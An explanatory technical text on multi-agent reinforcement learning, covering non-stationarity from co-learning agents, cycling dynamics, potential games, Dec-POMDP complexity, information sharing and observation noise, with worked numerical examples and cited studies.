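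Measuring can also change the thing measured. For example, a health app user who receives too many surveys may lose interest. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, model an agent that chooses at each step whether to measure a hidden state, when measuring may do harm later. They prove that measuring can still raise the value of the best policy and reduce the data needed to learn it. In their test application, the agent decides when to send the user a health intervention and when to send a survey.

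## Why other learning agents make the environment change

Even with perfect sensors, an agent that shares its environment with other learners faces non-stationarity, meaning that, from its point of view, the way its actions affect next states and rewards changes over time. This happens because the other agents' policies change, and those policies are not part of the state.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists non-stationarity among the four main difficulties of reinforcement learning and notes that having several agents often makes these difficulties worse.

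### What one agent faces

In a Markov game, the next state and the rewards depend on everyone's actions. An independent learner chooses only its own action, aᵢ, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Write a₋ᵢ for the others' actions and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that they choose those actions in state s. If their policies are fixed, the agent faces these transition probabilities and rewards:

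Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) R(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Each sum runs over all combinations of the other agents' actions, and R is the agent's own reward. P and R on the right describe the real environment and stay the same. But both formulas include π₋ᵢ, so Pᵢ and Rᵢ change when the other agents change their policies.

Suppose an agent's drone shares one charging point with another drone, which gets it whenever both fly there. If the other drone goes there 10% of the time in some state, the agent can charge with probability 0.9. If the other drone later goes there 60% of the time, that probability falls to 0.4. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's expected return can change in this way even if its own policy and the environment stay the same.

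The severity of this problem depends on why the other agents change. If they never change, the averages are constant and the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Q-learning then converges to the correct values for those partners, under the usual conditions.

If other agents act on a schedule, the agent needs to observe the time. For example, if another drone charges during every even-numbered hour, adding the hour to the state restores the Markov property. This works only if the schedule repeats. If the other drone's policy drifts steadily in one direction, the agent would need to track the total elapsed time, and it can't learn from repeated visits because each value occurs only once.

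If the other agents are learning too, adding a clock to the agent's state isn't enough, because their next actions depend on what the agent itself has done. The agent would need to add their tables of values to its state. The environment and all the agents' tables together form a Markov process, but no single agent observes all of it.

### A partner who changes sides

In a game where two agents each choose left or right, each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. There is only one state, so the observation never changes. While its partner chooses left 80% of the time, an agent earns an average of 0.8 by choosing left and 0.2 by choosing right. If the partner starts choosing left only 20% of the time, these values swap and right becomes the better choice.

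The agent can work out the partner's choice from its own reward, so every round is a sample of the partner's policy. Suppose the agent averages all its data. After 100 rounds its estimate of the partner's share of left is about 0.8. If the partner then switches, the expected estimate after n more rounds is

(100 × 0.8 + n × 0.2) / (100 + n)

Suppose an agent has correctly estimated an action's average reward at 0.8, and then another agent changes its behavior and the average drops to 0.2. If the first agent weights all past rewards equally, its expected estimate falls to 0.5 only after as many new rounds as it had old ones. After 100 old rounds it needs 100 new ones, and after 10,000 it needs another 10,000. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the expected estimate after n new rounds is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.5 after 7 rounds, however long the agent has been playing.

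| Learning rate | Rounds needed to notice the switch | Typical error while the partner stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all data, after 100 rounds | 100 | 0.04, and shrinking |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.17 |

With a constant learning rate, the estimate never settles. An error of 0.09 does little harm when the partner chooses left 80% of the time, but if the partner chose left 55% of the time, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would have its estimate on the wrong side of 0.5 about a third of the time. The classical convergence theorem excludes constant learning rates for this reason, so an agent that uses one to follow a changing partner loses the theorem's guarantee of convergence.

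An ordinary Q-learner is slower than the table suggests, because it keeps separate entries for left and right and updates only the entry for the action it just took. If it picks a random action 10% of the time, it tries right in one round in 20, so after the switch its entry for right stays near 0.2 for some time while its entry for left falls quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two entries cross after roughly 22 rounds instead of 7.

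Exploration by other agents also makes real changes harder to spot. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the probability that at least one of n agents is exploring at a given step, if each explores with probability ε:

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ten agents each explore independently 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is exploring at any given step. An agent with a high learning rate will adjust to these random moves as if they were new policies, and the others may then adjust to it. This gives an agent a reason to learn slowly, even though learning fast helps it keep up with real changes in the other agents' policies.

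### When the past starts to matter

*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which other learners make an agent's environment non-Markovian. It introduces two concepts for this: divergent learning paths, where different pasts leave the other agents with different policies, and whether the agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

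Suppose the partner in the left-or-right game is a Q-learner that picks the side with the higher estimated value 95% of the time. If the agent has chosen left for the last 50 rounds, the partner has probably learned to choose left, and left will earn 1 with probability 0.95. If the agent has been choosing right, left will earn 1 with probability 0.05. The agent's current observation is the same in both cases, so knowing the past rounds helps predict the reward. Past rounds would not help if the partner had stopped learning, or if the partner's choice had no effect on the agent's rewards or next states.

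The partner's policy is in effect a hidden part of the state, and the agent can influence it. If the agent keeps going left, it can teach the partner to go left. An independent learner's table has no entry for the benefit of influencing the partner.

Old experience misleads agents for the same reason. Agents with neural networks usually store their past steps and train on random samples of them. Suppose the store holds the last 1,000 rounds and the partner switched sides 100 rounds ago. If the agent tried both sides equally often throughout, the average stored reward for choosing left is still about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Left will look better until half the store has been replaced. Training longer on the same store doesn't help, because most of the data is out of date.

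The agent's stored data do not come from any one stable set of policies, a problem Lin and colleagues call policy drift. Each record was accurate when the agent made it, so checking the sensors would find nothing wrong.

### Agents that chase each other

Learning agents can repeatedly fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. Suppose one agent in the left-or-right game goes left and the other goes right. Each learns that it should switch. If both switch at once, they end up on opposite sides again, and this can repeat indefinitely.

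When agents' interests conflict, they can keep changing their actions in response to each other even if they take turns. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both start with heads, the second player does better by switching to tails. The first then does better by switching to tails too, the second by switching back to heads, and the first by doing the same, which returns them to the start.

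The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In it, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. Gradual learning does not necessarily lead there. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of heads, so that the first player's expected reward is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If both follow their own gradient with learning rate η, the updates are

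p ← p + 4η(q − 1/2)

q ← q − 4η(p − 1/2)

Each joint update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 32 updates, nearly doubling their distance from it each time. If they start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, then within 90 updates one of them is showing the same side every time. After that, they keep circling near the edge.

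Over a long run each player still breaks about even. But an engineer who stops training gets a policy from partway through a cycle, and an opponent who knows that policy can beat it. Averaging the policies over the whole run solves the problem in this game. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) note in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that this remedy depends on a convexity property that games with several states lack.

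Cycling also depends on the algorithm. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) cites a proof that Q-learning converges in two-player zero-sum games with a single state, such as matching pennies, if both players always keep some randomness in their choices. It also cites a game devised by Shapley in which Q-learners keep oscillating.

### Why independent learners often succeed

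Independent learners often do well in practice, which is a strong reason to doubt that non-stationarity is a fatal problem. Matignon and colleagues list successes in controlling a robot arm, transporting objects with several robots and managing city traffic. Independent learning also scales well. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners need 42 table entries per state in total, while a table of joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

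These successes show that an agent can learn something useful without a convergence guarantee, but not that it will do so reliably. Matignon and colleagues also report that the same algorithms can coordinate well on one task and fail on another.

Part of the explanation is that many of these tasks are cooperative. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, study games that have a potential function Φ. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others don't, the change in that agent's value equals the change in Φ:

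Vᵢ(new policy, others) − Vᵢ(old policy, others) = Φ(new policy, others) − Φ(old policy, others)

The simplest case is a team with a shared reward, where Φ is the shared value. Each agent that follows its own gradient then also follows the gradient of Φ, so all the agents are optimizing the same function. They still make the environment non-stationary for one another, but if their steps are small enough, their combined changes increase Φ.

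Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent policy-gradient learners come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, where a single function captures how much each agent gains or loses by changing its own policy. The bound on the number of updates is proportional to 1/ε² if the agents know their gradients exactly, or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. Cutting ε by a factor of ten therefore multiplies the bound by 100 in the first case and by a million in the second. All agents must observe the full state. Having such a function within each state isn't enough, because the agents' actions affect which state comes next, and the game as a whole may then not have one.

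A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with one state and two agents that share their reward. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose a with probabilities p and q, the first agent's gradient is 3q − 1. This is negative whenever q is below 1/3, so two agents that both start below 1/3 push each other towards b and stay there. With small gradient steps, the agents end up at b whenever p + q starts below 2/3, which is the case for 22% of starting points. A central controller that chose both actions together would not get stuck at b.

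Zhang and colleagues show that a large enough bonus for random behaviour removes such traps because it leaves the objective with only one peak. In this example, the peak near action b disappears once the bonus exceeds about 0.32 times the entropy of each agent's policy (a measure of its randomness). Just above that level, the agents settle on a policy that chooses action a over 99% of the time and earn almost the full 2. A larger bonus moves the remaining peak further from the best policy. At 0.8 times the entropy, the agents choose action a about 89% of the time and earn 1.59 on average.

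The paper's main results apply to networks where distant agents have little influence and each agent's next state depends directly only on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states. Without the bonus, the results guarantee only that the learners approach a point where the gradient is small, apart from approximation errors. In simulated chains of machines, agents whose value estimates covered only their immediate neighbours earned 0.68 each. Covering neighbours up to three links away lowered this to 0.39 when the value estimate had 16 adjustable numbers, but made no difference when it had 32. So information about other agents helps a learner only if the learner has the capacity to use it.

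### Holding still and moving at different speeds

Another approach, from Arslan and Yüksel, is to make the environment stationary for a while by dividing learning into phases. During a phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following one policy, apart from a small fixed amount of exploration. Because no agent changes its policy, each one faces a Markov decision process. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is close to the best reply keeps it. Any other agent keeps its policy with some probability and otherwise switches to a near-best reply.

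That reluctance to switch keeps the agents in the left-or-right game from swapping sides forever. If each agent stays put with probability 1/2, there is a 50% chance after each phase that exactly one switches, and then they match.

The agents also reset their tables at the start of each new phase, which limits the influence of outdated experience. A follow-up, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019), uses the same combination of fixed policies and reset tables.

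Arslan and Yüksel prove that in weakly acyclic games, the agents will be at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired if the phases are long enough and exploration is rare enough. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any set of deterministic policies, some series of best replies by one agent at a time leads to a deterministic equilibrium. Team problems satisfy this condition, but matching pennies doesn't because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

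The method was tested on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two agents. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Both agents see a signal that shows, with 70% accuracy, whether they both cooperated in the previous round.

| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 53% |
| 50 | 78% |
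| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Two of the 16 possible pairs of policies are equilibria, so picking a pair at random would give an equilibrium 12.5% of the time. Short phases do little better because the agents choose their replies from poor estimates. The 99% is less impressive than it looks, since one of the two equilibria is for both agents to defect all the time. The method stops the agents from constantly adjusting to each other but does not select the better outcome. The agents also need some coordination to start and end their phases together.

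In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, Daskalakis and colleagues avoid phases by having one player learn much faster than the other. The fast player nearly always plays a best reply to the slow one, so the slow player in effect learns against its worst-case opponent.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose the slow player wants to match and shows heads 70% of the time. The fast player shows tails, so the slow player loses 0.4 per round on average and reduces its share of heads. When that share drops below 50%, the fast player switches to heads and the slow player starts to raise it again. The slow player therefore ends up within a small step of the equilibrium, while the fast player keeps switching between heads and tails.

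The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it applies to that player's policies on average over training, not to the final policy. To guarantee a result within ε of equilibrium, the theorem sets the slow player's learning rate proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's proportional to ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the slow player's rate is about 32,000 times smaller. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these figures. The players must also agree in advance who will be slow, so they are not fully independent.

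### Settling on a mistaken view

Kara and Yüksel's convergence theorem for non-Markovian environments also applies to several agents. If all the agents keep their policies fixed and the long-run averages settle, each agent's table converges to the solution of its own averaged model. This leads to a weaker kind of stability that Kara and Yüksel call a subjective equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to the table it learns while all the agents follow their equilibrium policies.

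No agent then has a reason to change according to the table it has learned, but that table may be wrong. In the single-agent machine-repair example, always repairing a broken machine was stable in this sense when a repair cost 1, although an agent with more memory could do better. When a repair cost 1.3, neither repairing nor waiting was stable, so the agent kept switching between them.

If every agent observes the full state and the other agents' policies are fixed, the averaged model is correct. A subjective equilibrium is then also an ordinary equilibrium, apart from the effect of exploration. The two can differ when observations are incomplete.

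### Detecting that the others have changed

An agent that could detect when its partners had changed could learn slowly most of the time and discard old data only when necessary. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested whether such a change can be detected from the team's total reward per episode. In their task, a speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a listener, which has to move to the matching landmark. After 20,000 episodes, they changed either the reward or the landmarks' colours.

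Their detector averages the last eight episode rewards, measures how sharply that average is changing, and tests statistically whether recent values differ from earlier ones. They compared it with the same test on the average alone and on the raw rewards, using three training runs for each kind of change.

| Test applied to | Delay in episodes, new reward | False alarms before the change | Delay in episodes, new colours | False alarms before the change |
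|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the average (full detector) | 251 | 11 | 262 | 8 |
| The average alone | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| Raw rewards | Missed in 2 of 3 runs | 0 | Missed in 2 of 3 runs | 0.3 |

The test on the average alone may not have detected anything, although Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe this as a trade-off between speed and stability. It gave about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes. A detector that goes off that often will soon go off after any change, even one it hasn't detected, and delays of 104 and 52 episodes are about what chance would give. The full detector gave a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delays of about 250 episodes are better evidence of real detection. But it is sensitive to its settings. With the new colours, averaging ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes.

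By the time of a typical alarm, the agents had gathered about 6,300 steps of experience since the change. Their store could hold a million steps, the length of the entire training run, so nearly 99% of its contents still predated the change. At the end of training, half still did. The researchers did not test what the agents should do after an alarm.

A partner's learning is likely to be harder to detect than these changes, which the researchers made suddenly and to the task itself. A partner's policy often shifts a little at a time. Matignon and colleagues also point out that when reward falls, an independent learner can't tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, is exploring, or is behaving as before in a game that is random.

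Lin and colleagues propose letting agents observe each other's policies directly. A neural network's weights are of little use to another agent, so the researchers represent policies as program code. A language model reads the partner's code, writes a program that responds to it, and revises that program after test runs. The method worked in several small coordination games and in a grid world where agents must gather food together. It requires agents to disclose their code. Teammates can agree to this, but competitors may have good reason to refuse.

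## Why poor observations cost more when other agents are learning

An agent with good sensors can keep up with a changing partner by giving more weight to recent rounds. If its sensors are noisy but its world is fixed, it needs to average over many rounds so that random errors cancel out. When the sensors are noisy and the partner is also changing, the agent has to compromise between favoring recent rounds and averaging over many.

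### Noise that no longer averages out

The following model quantifies the conflict, though it is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose an agent is tracking the probability that its partner chooses left. That probability drifts by δ per round in one direction, and each reading of it has a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The agent estimates the probability by averaging its last n readings.

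The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. The readings are about n/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate also lags behind the partner by about δn/2. Adding the variance and the squared lag gives

squared error ≈ σ²/n + δ²n²/4

The error is smallest where the derivative, −σ²/n² + δ²n/2, equals zero. The best window is therefore

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With this window the lag term is half the size of the noise term, so the squared error that remains is 1.5σ²/n.

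Even a perfect sensor gives noisy readings here, because it shows the partner's choice in one round (1 for left, 0 for right) and not the probability of choosing left. When that probability is near 50%, the variance of the readings is about 0.25. The table compares this sensor with one whose errors raise the variance to 1. The typical error is the square root of the squared error.

| Drift per round | Best window, variance 0.25 | Typical error | Best window, variance 1 | Typical error |
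|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All readings | Shrinks to 0 | All readings | Shrinks to 0 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 0.069 | 126 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 0.148 | 27 | 0.235 |

If the partner never changes, the noisier sensor only slows the agent's learning. With a drift of 0.001, or ten percentage points in 100 rounds, the noisier sensor adds 0.040 to the typical error that more data will not remove. With a drift of 0.01, it adds 0.087. In this model, the same loss of sensor quality therefore does more harm the faster the partner changes.

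Errors of this size still do little harm when one side is clearly the better choice. But the model assumes that the agent knows δ and σ² and can pick the best window, so an agent without this knowledge could make larger errors. For example, if an agent averaged its last 1,000 readings with a drift of 0.001, the lag alone would put its estimate off by 0.5.

Any slow change, such as wear in a machine, would have the same effect. How a learning partner changes also depends partly on what the agent does, and the model leaves out this feedback.

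### A changed partner or a faulty sensor

Suppose a partner used to choose left 80% of the time, and the agent's sensor reported this correctly. The sensor now reports left in 68% of rounds. The partner may have changed its policy and now choose left 68% of the time. Or it may still choose left 80% of the time, while the sensor has become only 80% accurate:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The first product covers left choices that the sensor reports correctly, and the second covers right choices that it reports as left. The two causes can also combine, since a partner that chooses left 70% of the time and a sensor that is correct 95% of the time also give 68%. If the choices and the errors are independent from round to round, all these cases produce records with the same statistics. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of the 68% but wouldn't show what caused it.

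The agent's best action can depend on whether its partner has changed or its sensor is faulty. Suppose that matching the partner earns 1 and that a safe option earns 0.75 whatever the partner does. If the partner has changed, left earns 0.68 on average, so the agent should take the safe option. If the sensor is faulty, left still earns 0.80. An agent that has only the sensor's record must act the same way in both cases. If it chooses left, it loses 0.07 per round when the partner has changed, and if it chooses the safe option, it loses 0.05 per round when the sensor is faulty. It also can't tell whether to discard its old data, as it should if the partner has changed, or keep them, as it should if the sensor has failed.

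An agent can use its rewards to check whether its sensor is accurate, provided the rewards don't depend on the same sensor. Comparing average rewards is slow. Telling an average of 0.68 from one of 0.80 with 95% reliability takes about 140 rounds, and in that time a partner that drifts by 0.001 per round moves by 0.14, more than the 0.12 difference the agent is trying to measure. Comparing the sensor with the reward in each round is much quicker. When the agent chooses left, it can tell from its reward what the partner chose. A perfect sensor always agrees with the reward, while an 80% accurate one disagrees in a fifth of these rounds and has only a 4% chance of agreeing in 14 of them in a row.

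An agent that chooses the safe option gets none of this evidence, because the safe reward is the same whatever the partner does. It would need another check, such as a test of the sensor on an object whose position is known, a second sensor with independent errors, or reports from the partner about its own choices.

### What the other agents have seen

The standard model of a team whose members have different information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it with a set of states, a limited number of steps, and sets of actions and observations for each agent. The probability of each next state and the shared reward both depend on all the agents' actions. Each agent's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action.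 With one agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

An agent in a POMDP can update its belief about the state because it knows which action it took. In a Dec-POMDP the next state also depends on the partner's action, which the agent may not have seen. It has to predict that action from what the partner has probably observed. Let b(s, h₂) be the probability that agent 1 gives to state s and partner history h₂ together, and let π₂ be the partner's policy. If agent 1 takes action a₁, it should expect to arrive in state s′ with probability

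P(s′) = Σ b(s, h₂) P(s′ | s, a₁, π₂(h₂))

where the sum runs over all states and all histories the partner may have had. If the partner is learning, π₂ changes. An agent that still uses the old π₂ will then draw wrong conclusions from correct observations.

A small example shows how much reward a team can lose when agents don't know what their partners have seen. Two robots can lift a beam together. The beam is loose or stuck with equal probability. Lifting together earns 1 if the beam is loose and loses 1 if it is stuck. If only one robot lifts, the beam tips and the team loses 5. If neither lifts, the team earns nothing. Each robot has its own sensor, which is 90% accurate, and the sensors' errors are independent.

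A robot that reads "loose" is 90% sure that the beam is loose, but only 82% sure that its partner has also read "loose" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If both robots lift whenever they read "loose", one of them lifts alone in 18% of attempts, and the team's average reward is

0.405 − 0.005 − 0.18 × 5 = −0.50

The team does better if both robots always wait, which earns 0, and no other pair of policies beats that.

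| Who decides | Average reward, perfect sensors | Average reward, 90% accurate sensors |
|---|---|---|
| One controller for both robots | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Each robot alone | 0.50 | 0 |

The controller earns 0.40 even if it has only one of the two sensors. The same sensor errors therefore reduce a single decision-maker's reward by 0.10 and a two-robot team's reward by 0.50. The robots would gain by lifting on their own readings only if their sensors were more than about 95% accurate. Neither robot is learning in this example, so the extra loss comes entirely from the robots having separate information.

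### Why planning for a team is so hard

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP belongs to a much harder class of problems than planning for a single agent. With two or more agents and fewer steps than states, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given total reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, although finding one may take much longer.

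Dec-POMDPs provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, because they are NEXP-complete and P and NEXP are known to differ. Nobody has proved this for POMDPs, which are PSPACE-complete. If NEXP also differs from exponential time, as most experts believe, the hardest Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve.

For example, an agent with two possible readings, two actions and five steps can have 31 observation histories, counting the empty one at the start. It therefore has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion, and two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies.

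In a shorter conference version of the paper, online since 2013, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give a simpler proof by turning a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge grid can be covered with tiles when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. In the agents' version, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 if the agents' answers break a rule, for example by naming different tiles for the same square.

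Neither agent knows which square the other was given, so each agent's answer has to fit with every answer its partner might give. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, the environment reveals the two positions in just 40 steps, but each agent's policy must contain a tile for each of about a million squares.

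The longer 2002 proof covers teams whose combined observations always determine the state. A single controller that received all of those observations would have an ordinary MDP, which it could solve in polynomial time. So the difficulty can come entirely from how the information is divided among the agents. As with POMDPs, these are worst-case results, and many real tasks are easier.

### Sharing information

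Planning becomes much easier for a single agent when its readings are informative enough that old observations stop mattering. With several agents, informative readings are not enough. Liu and Zhang (2023) prove in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the agents' combined readings are informative but the agents share nothing. The problem is also PSPACE-hard if the agents share information but their readings are uninformative, because a team that shares everything is in effect one agent with a POMDP.

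When the readings are informative and the agents share enough information, planning and learning both take quasi-polynomial time. The sharing can be delayed, for example so that each agent knows all observations and actions up to the previous step and only its newest reading is private. Cars from the same fleet do roughly this when they exchange road reports with a short delay.

Sharing observations helps partly because an agent's beliefs then don't depend on its partner's policy. Suppose a robot can see whether its partner lifts. If the partner lifts whenever it reads "loose", seeing it wait is as informative as a 90% accurate reading of "stuck". But the robot learns nothing from seeing it wait if the partner has learned to wait whatever it reads. The robot can interpret its partner's behaviour only if it knows the partner's current policy, which keeps changing as the partner learns. Robots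 that share their past readings don't have to infer them from behaviour.

A planner can then use the shared record in place of the state. For each possible record, it chooses a rule for each agent, called a prescription, that maps the agent's private information to an action. Every agent has the same record, so each can work out the same prescriptions without further communication.

The record soon becomes too long. Two agents, each with two possible readings and two actions, produce 16 combinations per step and at least 16⁹ (about 69 billion) possible histories by the tenth step. The readings must therefore also be informative, so that the planner can ignore all but the recent part of the record.

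Liu and Zhang's guarantee is suited to small teams. Its bound raises the number of joint actions and observations to a power, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. The exponent is large when sensors are noisy, and in some of their sharing arrangements it also grows with the communication delay.

The guarantee also covers only equilibria, which can be poor. The two robots that lift whenever they read "loose" are at an equilibrium, but they lose 0.50 per attempt. Neither can raise the team's reward by changing only its own rule, because if one waits, the other will often lift alone. Liu and Zhang show that choosing the best prescriptions for a team is NP-hard even with two agents, unless the problem has helpful structure, such as a hierarchy in which each agent knows everything that the agents below it know.

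### Agents that affect each other only through rewards

Agents may manage without communication if they cannot affect each other's states. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study this case, which they call decoupled dynamics, in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*. Each agent's actions change only its own state, and its observations depend only on that state. The agents still affect each other's rewards, as wireless transmitters do when they share a channel.

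An agent in this setting can track its own state without knowing what its partners have seen. As its partners learn, its average rewards change but its transitions do not. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that independent learners, each using a window of its own recent observations and actions, can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, and this time does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

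The rewards must have a potential function, and the agents' beliefs must forget their starting points at a steady rate. If the gap between two beliefs shrinks by a share ρ at each step, a window of m readings adds at most

8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

to what an agent could gain by changing its policy, where H is the number of steps and each reward is at most 1. With 20 steps and ρ = 0.8, a window of seven readings adds about 0.2, out of a possible total of 20.

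The theorem, however, requires a very large amount of data. Its proof assumes that every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state. With a minimum of 10%, two actions per agent and a seven-step window, the number of episodes needed for each policy update includes a factor of about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. The theorem also guarantees only that one of the policies reached during training is close to an equilibrium, without identifying which one. It is the first proof that independent learning under partial observability can work in principle, but it doesn't establish how well the method will perform in a real system.

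### What centralised training can supply

Many practical systems combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm has access to all the agents' observations and actions, and sometimes to the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. Liu and Zhang regard this as another form of information sharing.

In centralised training, the algorithm can distinguish a changed partner from a faulty sensor by comparing the partner's real choices with the sensor's readings. It can also adapt the agents' policies to one another before deployment, and those policies stay fixed if the agents then stop learning.

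But at run time, an agent still doesn't know what its partner has just observed. In the beam example, centralised training can find the best pair of policies for robots that don't communicate, but that pair earns 0. If one robot could send its reading to the other before each attempt, they would earn 0.40. Centralised training also doesn't give an agent a way to tell whether a sensor has failed since training, or whether a partner has been replaced or has kept learning.

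### Conventions in place of beliefs

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found that agents often succeed at such tasks without beliefs about the state or about each partner.

In the main experiment, four agents each chose an action at every step and tried to predict what the others would choose. Their shared reward was the accuracy of these predictions. Each agent could observe the previous actions of its two neighbours, except for "blind" agents, which received no observations. Only some agents had memory. All of them learned independently with PPO. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed patterns.

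| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because all four had settled on simple, predictable patterns of action. Even the agents that could observe their neighbours acted in ways that depended very little on what they observed. When the partners changed, having sensors hardly helped.

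This is evidence that poor observations don't always do more harm when other agents are learning. Losing every observation lowered the score by about 10% for agents with memory and by 4% for those without. The loss was small because the partners were also learning and could become predictable. A team that stays together may need only a convention of predictable behavior, but it will do worse if a partner is later replaced or starts to behave differently.

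The agents could use their observations. In another experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained them from the start with two fixed partners that each repeated an action several times before moving to the next. These partners began each episode at a random point in the cycle, so the agents could not predict them with a fixed convention. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, while those without memory did worse and the blind ones failed.

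The same paper tests three popular benchmarks. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, agents relied on their observations, but agents without memory did almost as well as those with it. The players could see the whole discard pile, so they had less to remember. In MABrax, where several agents control different parts of one robot's body, agents without memory did better than those with it, and blind agents still made some progress on several tasks. Memory gave a large advantage only in SMAX, a combat game with random starting positions.

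A high score on a team benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with hidden information or unfamiliar partners. Tessera and colleagues tested only independent PPO with a separate network for each agent, so agents trained with a shared critic might behave differently.

### When a poorer view helps

In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) found cases in which agents learned faster, more steadily or more cooperatively when they could see less. They derived equations for how agents learn on average when they treat their observations as if they were states, and applied them to five small problems.

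In one problem, a single agent harvests a resource that grows back, such as a fish stock. When neighbouring stock levels were merged so that the agent could not tell them apart, in most cases it learned about 10% faster but ended up with a lower reward. In a few cases, merging led to rewards about 1% higher.

This is consistent with the rule, which Blackwell proved in a general form, that information never hurts a lone agent that uses it optimally. An agent that computed the best policy for average reward could not have gained from seeing less. These agents instead followed a fixed learning procedure that discounted future rewards, whereas Barfuss and Mann judged the result by average reward per step. The better coarse views led the agent to harvest as a more patient one would, which partly made up for the discounting.

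Poorer observations can also stabilise learning when agents keep adapting to each other. In a game based on penalty kicks, two players took turns as kicker and goalkeeper. When both could see which role they had, learning cycled or became chaotic. Making the observation wrong a quarter of the time did not stop this. When the players could not tell the roles apart, their rewards quickly settled at zero. Neither player was better off on average, since one player's gain is always the other's loss, but the outcome was easier to predict.

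Partial observability doesn't always have this steadying effect. Barfuss and Mann also studied a version of the two-state problem in which the agent must alternate between its actions. With useless observations and little exploration, the agent swung between always choosing one action and always choosing the other, and lost nearly 1 unit of reward per step. Once it could remember its last action, it learned the best policy after at most two updates.

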